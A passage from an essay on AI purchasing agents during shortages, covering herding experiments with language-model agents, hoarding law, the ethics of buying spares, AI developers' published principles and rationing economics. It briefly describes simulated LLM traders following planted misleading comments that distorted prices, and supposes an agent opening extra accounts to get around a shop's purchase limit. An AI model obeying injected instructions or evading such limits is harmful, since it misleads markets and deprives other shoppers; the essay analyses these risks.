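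In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested a repeated game closer to choosing the shorter queue. Eleven agents simultaneously picked one of two sides, and each agent won a point if its side was less crowded and lost a point otherwise. When six agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and five on the smaller Flash-Lite, the Pro agents did worse by 0.33 points per round. The Pro agents tended to lean the same way, and whenever all six picked the same side, it was the more crowded one. A single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents, though the difference was within the noise. The pilot had only one to three runs per setting.

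### Copying what other agents buy

Agents may also copy each other's choices when they can see them. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. These agents' choices moved away from independent judgment about nine times as far as people's had in an earlier experiment, or four times as far when the songs also appeared in order of popularity. The comparison is loose because the people downloaded different songs. In most of the models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

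Other experiments found less herding. In the Federal Reserve experiments described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that a herd effect from earlier research shrank, and sometimes vanished, when agents had to infer each other's opinions from a discussion instead of reading a tally. But online shops often show tallies, such as stock counts and bestseller ranks, so Hashemi and colleagues' design more closely resembles shopping. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), agents switched to their peers' answers most often when they had little confidence in their own and the peers seemed sure, so an agent unsure about a shortage may be especially easy to sway.

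Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less, while Ross and colleagues found that more capable models acted more alike. These findings can both be true because a capable model may ignore what other agents buy and still buy the same thing, having drawn the same conclusion from the same facts. Hiding sales counts from agents would reduce copying but would not stop them from independently making the same choice.

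The agreement does harm mainly when the shared conclusion is wrong. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so part of the error came from following bad instructions. A fake emergency order like the one that spread in Australia in November 2026 could have a similar effect. Whether all of an agent's clients stayed calm or rushed to buy would depend on whether the agent recognized the order as false.

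### The delivery-slot bots of 2020

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, shoppers in some big American cities could go days or weeks without finding an open grocery delivery slot. Vice's *People Are Making Bots to Snatch Whole Foods Delivery Order Time Slots* describes the tools programmers built in response. Most checked Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods for an opening and alerted the user. A bot by the data scientist Pooja Ahuja also took the slot and completed the order. These were simple scripts without a language model, but Ahuja's came close to being a purchasing agent.

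The developers disagreed about whether this was fair. One who went by Manfong admitted that such tools gave an unfair advantage over people who were "not tech-savvy", and set a browser extension to check only every 15 to 20 seconds. Ahuja had built the bot for people who could not safely go out, and argued that anyone who missed a slot could get one later when more opened. That argument holds only if enough slots open, because when they are scarce a faster bot changes who gets deliveries without adding any.

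Vice doesn't report how many slots bots took, so the harm to other shoppers is unclear. Instacart, another delivery service, told customers to avoid outside tools that offered to find or secure slots, according to Dark Reading's *Malicious Bots Infiltrate Online Food Delivery*. Amazon released slots throughout the day and, for a time, made new customers wait for an invitation. Releasing slots at unannounced times may have helped the bots, because a script, unlike a person, can check every few seconds. Amazon also planned a virtual queue, which would help people without bots more because refreshing the page doesn't move anyone forward.

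### Delays, varied thresholds and caps

A *random delay* would stop agents from all ordering in the same minute. In the example with a 6% warning, spreading the 200,000 orders over ten days means 20,000 a day, and the spare packs last three days instead of a few seconds. If officials withdraw the warning after two days, the agents have bought 40,000 packs and can cancel the remaining orders. If nothing changes, the shelves still end up empty. A delay is useful mainly when better information or a delivery is on its way, and only if each agent checks the news again before ordering. A client whose agent waits also loses its place to rivals whose agents do not.

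Varied thresholds could reproduce the mixed crowd. If the provider assigned them at random, a household that should buy at 5% might get a threshold of 15%, for no reason it would accept. It would be better to ask clients what they have at home, how much they can store and who depends on the good. Their answers would restore differences that a single default hides, and more of the spare packs would go to people who need them. Varied thresholds won't help if the warning is severe enough, because above 7% even households with different thresholds together want more than 60,000 packs.

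Agents can also vary their behaviour by each buying a spare only with a certain probability, but the right probability depends on how many households use the agent. At a 6% warning, if 10% of households use it and the rest decide for themselves, 15,000 packs are left for 20,000 agents, so each can buy with a probability of 75%. The probability falls to 35% if half the households use it, and to 30% if all do. Similarly, Chong and colleagues prove that in their game, randomising at a fixed rate cannot protect a model's users once enough players have adopted the model.

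Their experiment also suggests that the model shouldn't do the randomizing. They gave each agent a private random number to use as it liked. This made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of three settings but did not restore their advantage. Only about a sixth of those choices seem to have followed the number. Ordinary code can draw a random number and enforce the result, whatever the model writes.

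A *provider-wide cap* limits the total directly. If one provider serves all 200,000 households and stops at 50,000 spares, stocks hold at any warning level. But if two providers each serve half the households and cap spares at 60,000, they can order 120,000 between them. Each would need to keep to its share of 30,000, and it can work out that share only if shops publish their stock. The provider also has to decide who gets the spares. If it serves the earliest orders first, the fastest clients get them, as they did with delivery slots. A lottery or a test of need would avoid that.

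Hammond and colleagues also recommend using diverse models, watching for correlated behaviour, introducing updates gradually and pausing automated systems when they pass set limits. Gradual updates would be an easy way to soften shocks like the Gemini one. Using diverse models is less certain to work, because the capable models in Ross and colleagues' test were so alike.

### When restraint becomes an illegal agreement

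Competing firms might want their agents to agree on a limit, but this could break competition law in the United States and the European Union, which restricts agreements between rivals, including rival buyers. Suppose five pharmacy chains agree to order at most 1,000 packs each of a scarce medicine. The agreement weakens demand, which can lower the price the manufacturer receives and discourage it from making more. Each chain also learns how much its rivals will have to sell. Wanting to leave some of the medicine for hospitals would not by itself make the agreement lawful. These rules are mainly about businesses, so households are in a different position.

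Letting software negotiate is unlikely to protect the firms. Ballestero and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said that companies with mature AI governance must ask whether "the tool facilitates coordination with competitors". Agents that exchange order plans and agree on each firm's share would clearly do so.

A provider that sets one policy for its own product is in a different legal position, because it decides alone and its clients make no promises to each other. Its cap on orders resembles a shop's limit of two packs per customer. But a court might treat the provider as the go-between in an agreement among its clients if they are rivals and each accepts the cap on the understanding that the others will too, or if the provider uses one client's confidential plans to set another's orders. The risk is lower if the provider bases the cap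 on public stock figures, keeps clients' data separate and lets each client opt out, though opting out weakens the cap.

An agreement between two providers on a common cap is also an agreement between competitors, so each provider should set its own cap or seek legal clearance first. Having the manufacturer set the limit is usually simpler. If the manufacturer decides by itself to sell each pharmacy chain no more than 1,000 packs, the chains don't need to agree on a limit.

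## When buying ahead for a client becomes hoarding

An agent can hoard for its client even if all its orders are honest. To avoid that, it has to judge what the client reasonably needs and who else doesn't have enough, often with poor information about both.

### Four questions about a purchase

*How far does it go beyond need?* The number of packs is a poor guide, because households and firms use goods at different rates. Time is a better one:

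weeks covered = (stock on hand + supply line + new order) ÷ weekly use

The agent can compare how long the client's stock would last with the longest wait for new supplies the client is likely to face. Suppose two families each use one pack a week and want six packs at home. One lives above a supermarket and never waits more than a week, so it needs only one pack. The other gets a delivery every four weeks, sometimes two weeks late, so it needs all six.

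Whether buying ahead is hoarding depends partly on whether the good is scarce at the time. If the shop can refill the shelf before anyone leaves empty-handed, the client's extra packs don't deprive other shoppers.

Planning to use the goods rather than resell them is not much of an excuse for hoarding. Someone who clears a shelf during a shortage and sells the packs online at triple the price adds nothing to supply, but other people can still buy them. American shoppers who hoarded rice in 2008 kept most of it for themselves, which put it even further out of other people's reach.

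Whether buying ahead becomes hoarding depends partly on who goes without and what they lose. An agent seldom knows who those people are, but it usually knows what the good is for, whether there is a substitute, and how soon people suffer without it.

A purchase is hoarding when goods are scarce and the buyer takes more than they need. Resale and the losses to others affect how serious it is. A family that buys what it needs is not hoarding, even in a severe shortage. If the family filled its garage when goods were plentiful, it took nothing from anyone, but it is hoarding if it keeps topping up the garage during a shortage.

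### What governments tell households to keep

Official advice offers a rough measure of reasonable need. Britain's "Be Ready" campaign recommends three days of supplies. British guidance puts the minimum at 2.5 to 3 litres of drinking water per person per day, or 10 litres including cooking and washing. A family of four therefore needs 30 to 120 litres for three days. Buying 120 litres of bottled water for them is within the advice, though it may look like panic buying.

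Reasonable need depends on the product as well as the household. Japan's agriculture ministry recommends storing at least three days' worth of food, and preferably a week's. It promotes a method called *rolling stock*, in which a household buys slightly more than usual, eats the oldest food first and replaces what it eats. For toilet paper, the industry ministry suggests a month's supply, because about 40% of the country's production is in Shizuoka, a prefecture at risk of a major earthquake.

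The speed of buying matters as much as the amount. If every household in a country buys three extra days of food within one week, demand rises by 43% that week (3 ÷ 7), compared with about 4% if they spread the same purchases over ten weeks. A household that builds its stock gradually and replaces food as it eats it spreads out the buying, and adds no extra demand once the cupboard is full. An agent following advice to keep three days of food should therefore build the reserve while shops are well supplied, rather than buy it all when a scare begins.

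### What anti-hoarding laws forbid

The main American rule is section 102 of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4512 as *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018). It bars anyone from accumulating designated goods either "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption" or for resale above prevailing market prices. The wording goes back to the original Act of 1950, available on govinfo. A wilful violation can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

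The rule applies only to goods that the president, or an official acting for the president, has designated. In March 2020 President Trump gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) this power for medical supplies. HHS's *Notice of Designation of Scarce Materials or Threatened Materials* (2020) listed 15 categories, including respirators, ventilators, surgical gowns, gloves and the drug hydroxychloroquine. It took effect on March 25 and was due to end after 120 days, but in July HHS's *Extension of Designation of Scarce Materials or Threatened Materials* (2020) kept it in effect. The notice brought both prohibitions into force for these goods, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Defense Production Act Anti-Hoarding Provisions Invoked for Coronavirus* (2020). In an early case that April, federal prosecutors charged a Long Island shopkeeper with stockpiling masks and gowns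 and selling them at steep mark-ups.

This law would have given an agent little help in deciding when to stop buying in 2020. The list did not include food or toilet paper, although toilet paper was already seriously short in New York City eleven days before the notice took effect. HHS also did not put a number on "reasonable demands". The law applies to each buyer separately, so if 200,000 households each buy one reasonable spare and together empty the shops, none of them has broken it. Because the penalty is for wilful violations, a client that never checked how much its agent bought might escape it.

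Under the Philippine Price Act of 1992, a trader's stock of a basic good counts as initial evidence of hoarding if it is more than 50% above the trader's usual inventory and the trader unreasonably refuses or fails to sell it to the public. For a dealer that normally keeps 100 sacks of rice, the threshold is 150 sacks. The law measures usual inventory from the third month before inspectors find the stock, so it treats a dealer that stocked up well in advance more leniently than one that rushed to buy. But the Act covers only people who habitually produce, store or sell goods, so a household with 150 sacks of rice would fall outside it.

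Both laws make sensible guardrails for an agent. Neither would prevent most of what people did in November 2026.

### When early buyers do everyone a favour

Economists have long defended people who buy early and store. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith compared the grain merchant to a ship's captain who sees that provisions will run short and cuts the crew's rations early. When the merchant buys grain after the harvest, the price rises, so people eat a little less and some grain is left for the months before the next harvest. Smith thought the popular fear of such merchants was about as unfounded as the fear of witches.

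Suppose a town of 100 households uses 100 packs a week, and its shop receives 120 this week but only 80 next week. If some households buy the 20 surplus packs now and use them next week, everyone has a pack in both weeks. If they instead wait until next week to buy the 20 extra packs, only 60 are left for the other households, and many go without.

Even early buying adds to supply only if it leads a factory to make more or saves something the shop would have thrown away. If the shop would have kept the surplus in its storeroom, the households have only moved it to their cupboards. For the purchase to help, they also have to use their stock once the shortage begins. An anxious household may instead keep shopping and leave its spares untouched until the shortage is over, unlike Smith's merchant, who sells in the hungry months.

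The Bengal famine of 1943 shows that storing food can cause serious harm. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that speculation and panic buying turned a moderate shortfall in the rice crop into a much larger shortfall in the rice offered for sale. Prices rose until farm labourers and other poor workers could not afford rice, so the stored rice did little for them and their hunger did not add to market demand.

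### The argument for buying the spare

An agent that finds a scarce good on sale might reason like this:

1. An agent should serve its client.
2. A spare would protect the client.
3. One more purchase makes no difference to anyone else.
4. So the agent should buy the spare.

An agent's purpose is to serve its client, but a client cannot give it a permission that the client does not have. If it would be wrong for a parent to buy the last six tins of formula for a baby who needs two, it would be just as wrong for the parent's agent to buy them.

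Lawyers are the usual counterexample, since people expect them to press a client's case harder than fairness alone would allow. The philosopher David Luban has argued that a lawyer's role excuses this only to the extent that the legal system behind it is justified. In court, the other side also has a lawyer and a judge decides, but when an agent buys ahead during a shortage, nobody represents the family that will reach the shop an hour later.

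A spare often does protect the client, but a second spare protects much less than the first, medicines and formula expire, and in the typhoon test the extra stock usually cost its owners more than it saved. An agent should be able to state what risk the spare covers. If it can't, the purchase is unjustified even before considering anyone else's interests.

The argument depends mostly on the remaining claim, that one purchase makes no difference, because few people would defend buying a spare if they knew it would leave a particular neighbour without.

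### Does one pack make a difference?

When a product is going to sell out, a client who takes two packs instead of one leaves one later shopper without a pack. Using the earlier figures of $20 for a week without the good and $1 for storage, a client with a 10% risk of going without gains $1 on average from the spare. The shopper who misses out loses $20, unless they already have a pack at home.

If the client uses its spare pack next week instead of buying another, it leaves a pack for someone else. Other shoppers then get as many packs overall as if the client had never bought the spare, but the stranger has still gone a week without one. If the client keeps the spare throughout the shortage, other shoppers remain one pack short.

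The effect is harder to trace when the client buys from a large warehouse. Shelly Kagan discusses a similar case in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), in which a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time. Most customers have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so on average each customer causes one more chicken to be ordered.

The same reasoning applies to a scarce good. If a shop orders a pallet of 48 packs each time it sells 48, then 47 of every 48 purchases don't affect the region's stock, and one takes a whole pallet from it. A buyer who doesn't know which purchase triggers the order should expect each pack bought to take, on average, one pack from other shops.

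Mark Budolfson has objected that real supply chains have slack. Shops round their orders, keep surplus stock and throw some of it away, so one purchase may have far less than a one in 48 chance of changing anything upstream. This objection is a good one for chickens in an ordinary week, but in a shortage the slack disappears first, and every pack on a pallet has a buyer waiting.

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky argued that some collective harms may have no trigger at all. In Jonathan Glover's well-known example of thinly spread harm, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every bowl. The villagers lose their whole lunch, yet no single bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice. Similarly, if one hospital buys an extra 100 bags of saline and the supplier spreads the shortfall over 5,000 other hospitals, each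 loses a fiftieth of a bag on average. But bags don't divide, so some hospitals will receive one bag fewer, and Kagan's averaging applies again.

Nefsky's later article, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), gives another reason for restraint. An act can help prevent a harm even if it would not change the outcome by itself, as long as the harm might still happen partly because too few people acted that way. So an agent has a reason to leave a pack on the shelf while a shortage is still avoidable. That reason disappears once the shelf is certain to empty, but by then each pack clearly makes a difference to the next shopper. Together, the two arguments cover most shortages.

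A client who objects that another hoarder will take the pack anyway is sometimes right, which weakens the case for restraint but doesn't remove it. If other stockpilers take four in ten of the packs left behind, leaving one still does 60% as much good, on average, as it would if nobody else were stockpiling.

A provider that sets the policy for many agents can't claim that its choice makes no difference. In the earlier example with 200,000 households and a 6% warning, a default that made every household buy would add 150,000 orders to those that households would have placed anyway, and whoever wrote the default would be responsible for those extra orders. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, similarly describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different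 users sending the same message.

Anthropic uses that exercise mainly to think about users with different motives, a few of whom might misuse an answer. In a shortage, all 1,000 clients may be honest parents whose reasonable requests together cause harm. The exercise extends naturally to that case, but a model would have to extend it on its own. A small firm with one agent doesn't buy on that scale, so the argument about the single pack has to be enough for it.

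### What an agent owes to people it does not serve

One answer is that the agent should be loyal within the law, buying whatever its client wants unless a law, a contract or a shop's limit forbids it. There are reasons for this beyond the client's self-interest. The agent knows its client's needs but almost nothing about anyone else's, while officials and shops can see total stocks and set limits that apply to everyone. People can also vote officials out or complain to a shop. If every agent decides who deserves a scarce good, clients may face thousands of inconsistent private rationing systems that they never chose. Clients who can't trust their agents to buy may also go back to buying in person, and panic like everyone else.

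But this view works only if the limits are in place when the shortage begins. In 2020 the American designation came late and covered few goods. Fast agents would make such a delay more harmful, because they could empty the shops before officials had drafted a notice.

If loyalty is limited by harm to others, an agent can put its client first but can't buy everything the client wants. John Locke's theory of property sets similar limits. Locke thought that people could take things from nature if they left "enough, and as good" for others and did not take so much that it spoiled. Shoppers pay for goods rather than taking them from nature, but his two conditions match the questions about scarcity and need. Under this view, the agent may buy the last pack if the client needs it, but not to give the client a third spare.

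A client may take the pack it needs, even if the next household then goes without, when both want it for the same use. This is ordinary competition, like buying the last concert ticket, which does not injure the next person in line. That comparison is much less convincing when the client gains $1 of protection and the next household loses $20, particularly if the good is a medicine.

On the most demanding view, the agent should weigh everyone's need equally, whoever it works for. A vial of insulin does more good for a patient with none than for one with a month's supply, whichever of them is the agent's client. This view is strongest for a provider with many clients. If the household that goes without is also a customer, loyalty can't settle the matter, because the provider owes it to both. The view is hard for a single agent to carry out, because the agent would have to guess strangers'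 needs, clients would learn to exaggerate theirs, and few people would hire an agent that might leave what they need for someone else.

Loyalty limited by harm is the most defensible of these views for an agent that serves one client, because the agent can know most of what it has to judge, such as its client's stock and whether the good is scarce. Equal weighing suits a provider that has to divide a capped amount among its own customers, or a health department that can see every hospital's stock. The disagreement hardly matters when the good is plentiful, since buying a spare then harms nobody.

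### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic comes close to the harm-limited view. In its constitution, it wants Claude to act like a contractor who "won’t violate safety codes that protect others" when clients' wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but not represent its interests, so Claude should not weigh both sides' interests equally, at least in that setting.

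Anthropic also lists factors for judging a possible harm, and most of them apply well to a shortage, including the harm's probability, its severity, the number of people affected and whether it would have happened anyway. Claude should take care when it helps with acts that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", which fairly describes most hoarding. The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user requests. This matters for a purchasing agent because it chooses most of its orders itself. A parent who asks for ten tins bears more of the responsibility than one whose agent decided on ten. Yet Anthropic also warns against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and an agent that buys too little could leave a client without medicine.

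OpenAI gives more weight to the people who instruct its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company worried that training models to act on its view of the social good would make it a judge of morality for everyone.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions don’t explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. If an agent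 buys the last ten packs of a product for a client, a foreseeable consequence is that other shoppers will find none left.

A client may be able to override some of this concern for other shoppers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, but a user can explicitly override a "user" rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from root to user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported that Claude Opus, when asked, thought it made no practical difference. If a shortage for other shoppers counts as a side effect, a client could perhaps tell the agent to ignore it, though the broader principle of minimizing harm would still apply.

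The guidance on side effects is also hard to apply to purchases. OpenAI wants actions to be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. A purchase looks reversible to the client, who can often return a surplus pack next month, but a return then doesn't help the family that needed the pack this week.

Both companies leave the hardest judgments to the model. Their general principles don't settle whether outbidding another shopper or buying before them counts as harm, how much added safety for a client justifies a given loss to a stranger, or whether an agent should add up small effects across thousands of clients, so two agents could follow the same principles faithfully and buy very different amounts.

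### Insulin, saline, formula and flour

A person with type 1 diabetes can die within days without insulin. Suppose the client uses two vials a month, has two at home, and the next delivery could be a month late. Another two vials would cover the delay, but the prescription allows six. Under the p × L rule, the agent could buy all six, and many more, because L is so large. But L is just as large for the next patient. For a life-saving good, the agent therefore can't rely on the client's own calculation to decide when to stop buying.

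An agent that is loyal within the law would buy all six vials. An agent that weighs the client and other patients equally might buy none yet and leave the two vials for a patient who has run out, but the client would then have to trust that a late delivery will still arrive in time. A harm-limited agent would buy two, which is the best of the three choices. Unopened insulin keeps for months in a refrigerator, so a good agent would have built that reserve before the shortage.

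When a hospital's agent buys extra supplies during a shortage, it protects the hospital's own patients but may leave patients elsewhere without enough. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene closed a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of America's intravenous fluids, and Baxter at first limited hospitals to 40% of their usual supply. Many hospitals were able to use less by postponing operations and giving some patients fluids by mouth. Suppose a hospital normally uses 1,000 bags of saline a week, of which 600 are for urgent care. A two-week reserve would be 2,000 bags at the normal rate, but 1,200 for urgent care alone.

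If the agent buys the other 800 bags, it protects scheduled operations while another hospital may be short of saline for emergencies. A loyal agent could argue that the hospital is responsible for its own patients. Under the harm-limited view, the agent should stop at about 1,200 bags during the shortage, provided that doctors, not the software, have decided which uses are urgent. Equal weighing might also send some of those 1,200 bags to other hospitals, but only someone who can see those hospitals' stocks could make that decision sensibly.

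The number of tins bought is an especially misleading sign of hoarding when a family has a baby and no shop nearby. Suppose a tin of infant formula lasts three days and the family gets a delivery every three weeks, sometimes a week late. It needs ten tins to cover 28 days. A family across the road from a supermarket that restocks twice a week would be hoarding if it bought that many. During the American formula shortage of 2022, some chains limited customers to three tins per purchase. Three tins last nine days, so the limit would leave the remote family without formula for most of the time between deliveries.

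All three views support ten tins for this family, but they differ on how to get them. An agent that follows only the law might open extra accounts to get around the limit, since breaking a shop's terms is not always illegal. That would defeat a rule meant to leave tins for other babies. Explaining the family's situation and asking the shop for an exception is slower but fairer. Governments can help more by acting earlier in the supply chain. A memorandum by President Biden, reprinted in the U.S. Code, let the health secretary decide how to allocate formula ingredients nationwide and put no limit on what parents could buy.

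Buying extra flour for a small bakery is different because the buyer who goes short as a result may be a company. Suppose the bakery uses 20 sacks a week and wants three weeks' extra stock, or 60 sacks, because a chain with 300 shops is buying heavily. If the chain ends up 60 sacks short, it loses a little profit and its customers still find bread. If another small bakery ends up short, it may have to close for three weeks. The agent often can't tell which buyer will go short, so the bakery should buy only enough extra flour to cover the longest delay it can reasonably expect.

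The size of the bags the agent buys also matters. In Britain in the spring of 2020, mills had plenty of flour but could not pack small bags fast enough for home bakers. Households normally bought only about 4% of the country's flour through shops. An agent buying for a bakery would have taken flour from those households if it bought supermarket bags, but not if it bought large sacks.

The chain's own purchases deserve more scrutiny. If each of its 300 shops uses 20 sacks of flour a week, six weeks' stock is 36,000 sacks, as much as the three-week reserves of 600 small bakeries. Buying that much at once could strip the market, even though six weeks' stock may look reasonable for the chain. An agent for a buyer that large has to consider how its purchases affect total supply, as well as how long they will last the client. If the chain wants the extra flour to keep it from its rivals, the purchase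 is hoarding however few weeks it covers, because the chain doesn't need those sacks for baking.

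## Taking less or waiting: rules for an agent in a shortage

An agent that has decided not to hoard still has to choose whether to order today and how much. This choice depends partly on how the seller divides the stock, because a pack the agent leaves may go to whoever pays most, arrives first or needs it most.

### Price, queue, equal limit or assessed need

A seller with too little stock can raise the price, serve people in the order they arrive, give everyone the same limit, or try to find out who needs the good most. Defenders of higher prices argue that people who need a good more will pay more for it, and critics reply that people with more money will also pay more. *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective…?* (Weitzman, 1977) includes both arguments in one model.

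In the model, a household's purchases depend on its need, the price and how much it minds spending another dollar. An ideal division gives each household what it would buy if everyone had the same income. Equal rations miss this ideal because needs differ, and a market price misses it because incomes differ. Weitzman measures each miss by its average square, which gives a simple comparison:

advantage of price over equal rations = variance in purchases due to need − variance in purchases due to income

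Suppose households normally get 12 packs a month on average, but large households need 2 more and small ones 2 fewer. At the usual price, rich households buy 1 pack more than their ideal amount and poor ones 1 fewer. Equal rations would leave every household 2 packs from its ideal, so selling at the usual price does better. If supply then falls to 8 packs per household and the price triples, the effect of income in Weitzman's model also triples, to 3 packs.

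| Household | Ideal share | Share at the market price | Equal ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, poor | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Small, rich | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Large, poor | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Large, rich | 10 | 13 | 8 |

Allocating by price now misses by 3 packs and equal rations still miss by 2, so rationing does better. In this example the two methods tie when the price doubles. The case for rationing an essential good therefore gets stronger as the shortage gets worse, unless the higher price attracts extra supply. Weitzman's model leaves out that extra supply because it treats supply as fixed, as the panic-buying models do when they assess price controls.

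When a seller uses price to allocate scarce goods, an agent needs a maximum price that its client chose calmly, before the shortage. The agent also shouldn't assume that a client who can outbid others needs the goods more.

Under an equal limit, the agent should buy only what its client needs, up to the limit. The small households in the table may buy 8 packs but need only 6. If their agents take 6 and the shop offers the spare packs to the large households, everyone gets the ideal share. Weitzman assumes that everyone takes the full ration, but an agent that knows how much its client uses can take less.

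Weitzman does not consider queues. Among people, queueing gives some indication of need because waiting takes time, though it also favours those with time to spare. An agent gives up almost nothing by waiting, so places in a queue of agents go mostly to the fastest, as happened with the delivery-slot bots in 2020. An agent in a queue should take one place per client and give it up if the client no longer needs the good.

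Dividing goods by assessed need could come closest to the ideal, but only if agents honestly report their clients' stock, use and open orders, and whoever divides the goods can check these reports.

### What purchase limits achieve

Limits on how much each shopper may buy are popular, but a typical limit removes only part of a buying surge. O'Connell, de Paula and Smith (2021), in *Preparing for a pandemic*, studied the purchases of 17,093 British households before the first Covid-19 lockdown. In the 30 product categories with the largest increases, households bought 44% more than usual on average in the four weeks before lockdown. A limit of two units per visit would have cut that increase to 34%, even if nobody had tried to get around it. In the eight categories where purchases rose by more than half, the limit would have cut the average increase from 66% to 55%.

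The limit has so little effect because about 70% of the increase came from households buying more often. Most of that came from more households than usual buying these products at all. A household that buys one bag of pasta two weeks early stays within the limit. In the earlier example of 100 households, a limit of two packs would not have stopped any of the 30 that bought a spare.

This estimate leaves out any calming effect of fuller shelves. Edward Anderson, a management professor, argues in UT Austin News' *Consumers Aren't the Only Ones Who Need to Ration* that limits calm shoppers when factories are still producing normally, because people who see plenty of eggs worry less about running out. When production has fallen, a limit can still change who gets the remaining packs, so Anderson goes too far in saying that limits then have no useful effect.

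Purchasing agents could weaken limits because an agent can place another order in a second, while a person who wants two more packs has to make another trip. To restrain agents, a limit would need to apply to each household's total purchases over a week or a month.

*How Purchase Limits Can Backfire During Disaster Preparedness* (Hofer, 2026) summarizes several experiments in which people imagined shopping for goods such as bottled water before a disaster. Higher purchase limits led them to buy more because they took the limit as a guide to how much to buy. Expected regret had the opposite effect, but it was weaker. Hofer advises shops to match limits to what a typical household needs. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much a badly chosen limit would matter.

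None of this work tests whether announcing a limit sets off buying. British supermarkets introduced their limits after the surge, and Hofer's experiments varied the size of the limit, not how much notice people had. Timing probably matters. A limit that starts next Monday gives shoppers a reason to buy on Sunday, much as advance notice of restrictions causes a rush in Noda and Teramoto's model. A limit that starts at once removes that reason at the shop that imposes it, but it may still alarm people and send them to other shops.

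An agent that sees a new limit should not assume that the product is scarce, because the shop may only be taking precautions. It should also work out how much its client needs before it reads the limit, so that it does not order four just because the limit is four.

### Moral appeals and instructions to agents

Asking people to hold back may do more than reassuring them. *Moral appeals reduce simulated panic buying behaviour* (Dutta-Powell, Powell and Fung, 2023) reports an online experiment with 2,002 Australian adults, run for the Behavioural Insights Team. Participants read about an invented Covid-19 outbreak and then saw one of three messages or none. They chose a product, said how much they would need for two weeks at home, and decided whether to buy more. The game was a prisoner's dilemma, so each person did best by buying extra.

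About 20% of the people who saw no message bought more than they needed. A moral appeal, which said that greedy shoppers would leave the most vulnerable without, lowered that share by 8.6 percentage points, or 42%. A message about norms, which asked people to think of others and added that "most people do the right thing", lowered it by 8 points, or 39%. The last message said that Australia produces three times as much food as it consumes. It made people less likely to expect empty shelves, but over-buying fell by about 3 points, which could have been chance.

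The successful messages did not make people trust each other more. About two thirds of participants trusted other shoppers only slightly or not at all, whichever message they saw. Many people apparently held back even though they expected others not to, which is encouraging for situations where reassurance can't work.

The effect could be much smaller in a real shortage. Participants had at most 50 cents at stake in the choice, and all of them, including those who saw no message, had read that buying more than they needed could affect others. When Dutta-Powell and colleagues asked people what they intended to buy, the moral appeal moved the average answer by only 0.1 on a seven-point scale.

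Nobody seems to have tested such appeals on purchasing agents, and there is reason to doubt they would work as well. An agent may over-order because it miscalculates how much it needs, whereas a shopper who feels greedy usually knows what a normal amount is. In the typhoon test, the agents already had instructions to minimize costs for the whole chain, and three of the four models still ordered too much. Telling an agent to think of the vulnerable won't correct an order that is too large because it leaves out the 8 units already on the way.

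A useful instruction would give the agent a quantity, such as "keep enough for 14 days, including goods on order". An appeal might still help where an agent does the sum correctly but must then judge, for example, whether a client's wish for a third spare is reasonable.

The source of an appeal also matters. If an agent obeyed every appeal it found online, a rival buyer could post one and take the goods the agent left. The client's instructions, the provider's rules and the seller's terms should set the agent's limits, and the agent should treat other appeals as information to check. The Australian result may be more useful on the screen where a client chooses how much stock the agent should keep at home, because a person makes that choice.

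### The saline shortage of 2024

Hospitals have long experience of sharing out scarce goods by need. After Hurricane Helene closed its North Carolina factory, Baxter set each hospital's share of intravenous fluids by past orders and medical need, according to *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* (Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues, 2026). Baxter initially limited its most heavily used fluids to 40% for direct customers and 10% for distributors. On October 9 it raised both shares to 60% and gave designated children's hospitals 100%, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024).

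Hospitals could not easily turn to another supplier. B. Braun, a rival manufacturer, put its products on "protective allocation", according to Fierce Healthcare's *US hospitals prep for supply chain constraints in wake of Baxter International*. In Gorgens and colleagues' survey, nine hospitals had backup suppliers, but none got enough from them to end its shortage. Some Baxter products did not return to full allocation until January 21, 2025, according to Baxter's *Product Allocations for U.S. IV Products*.

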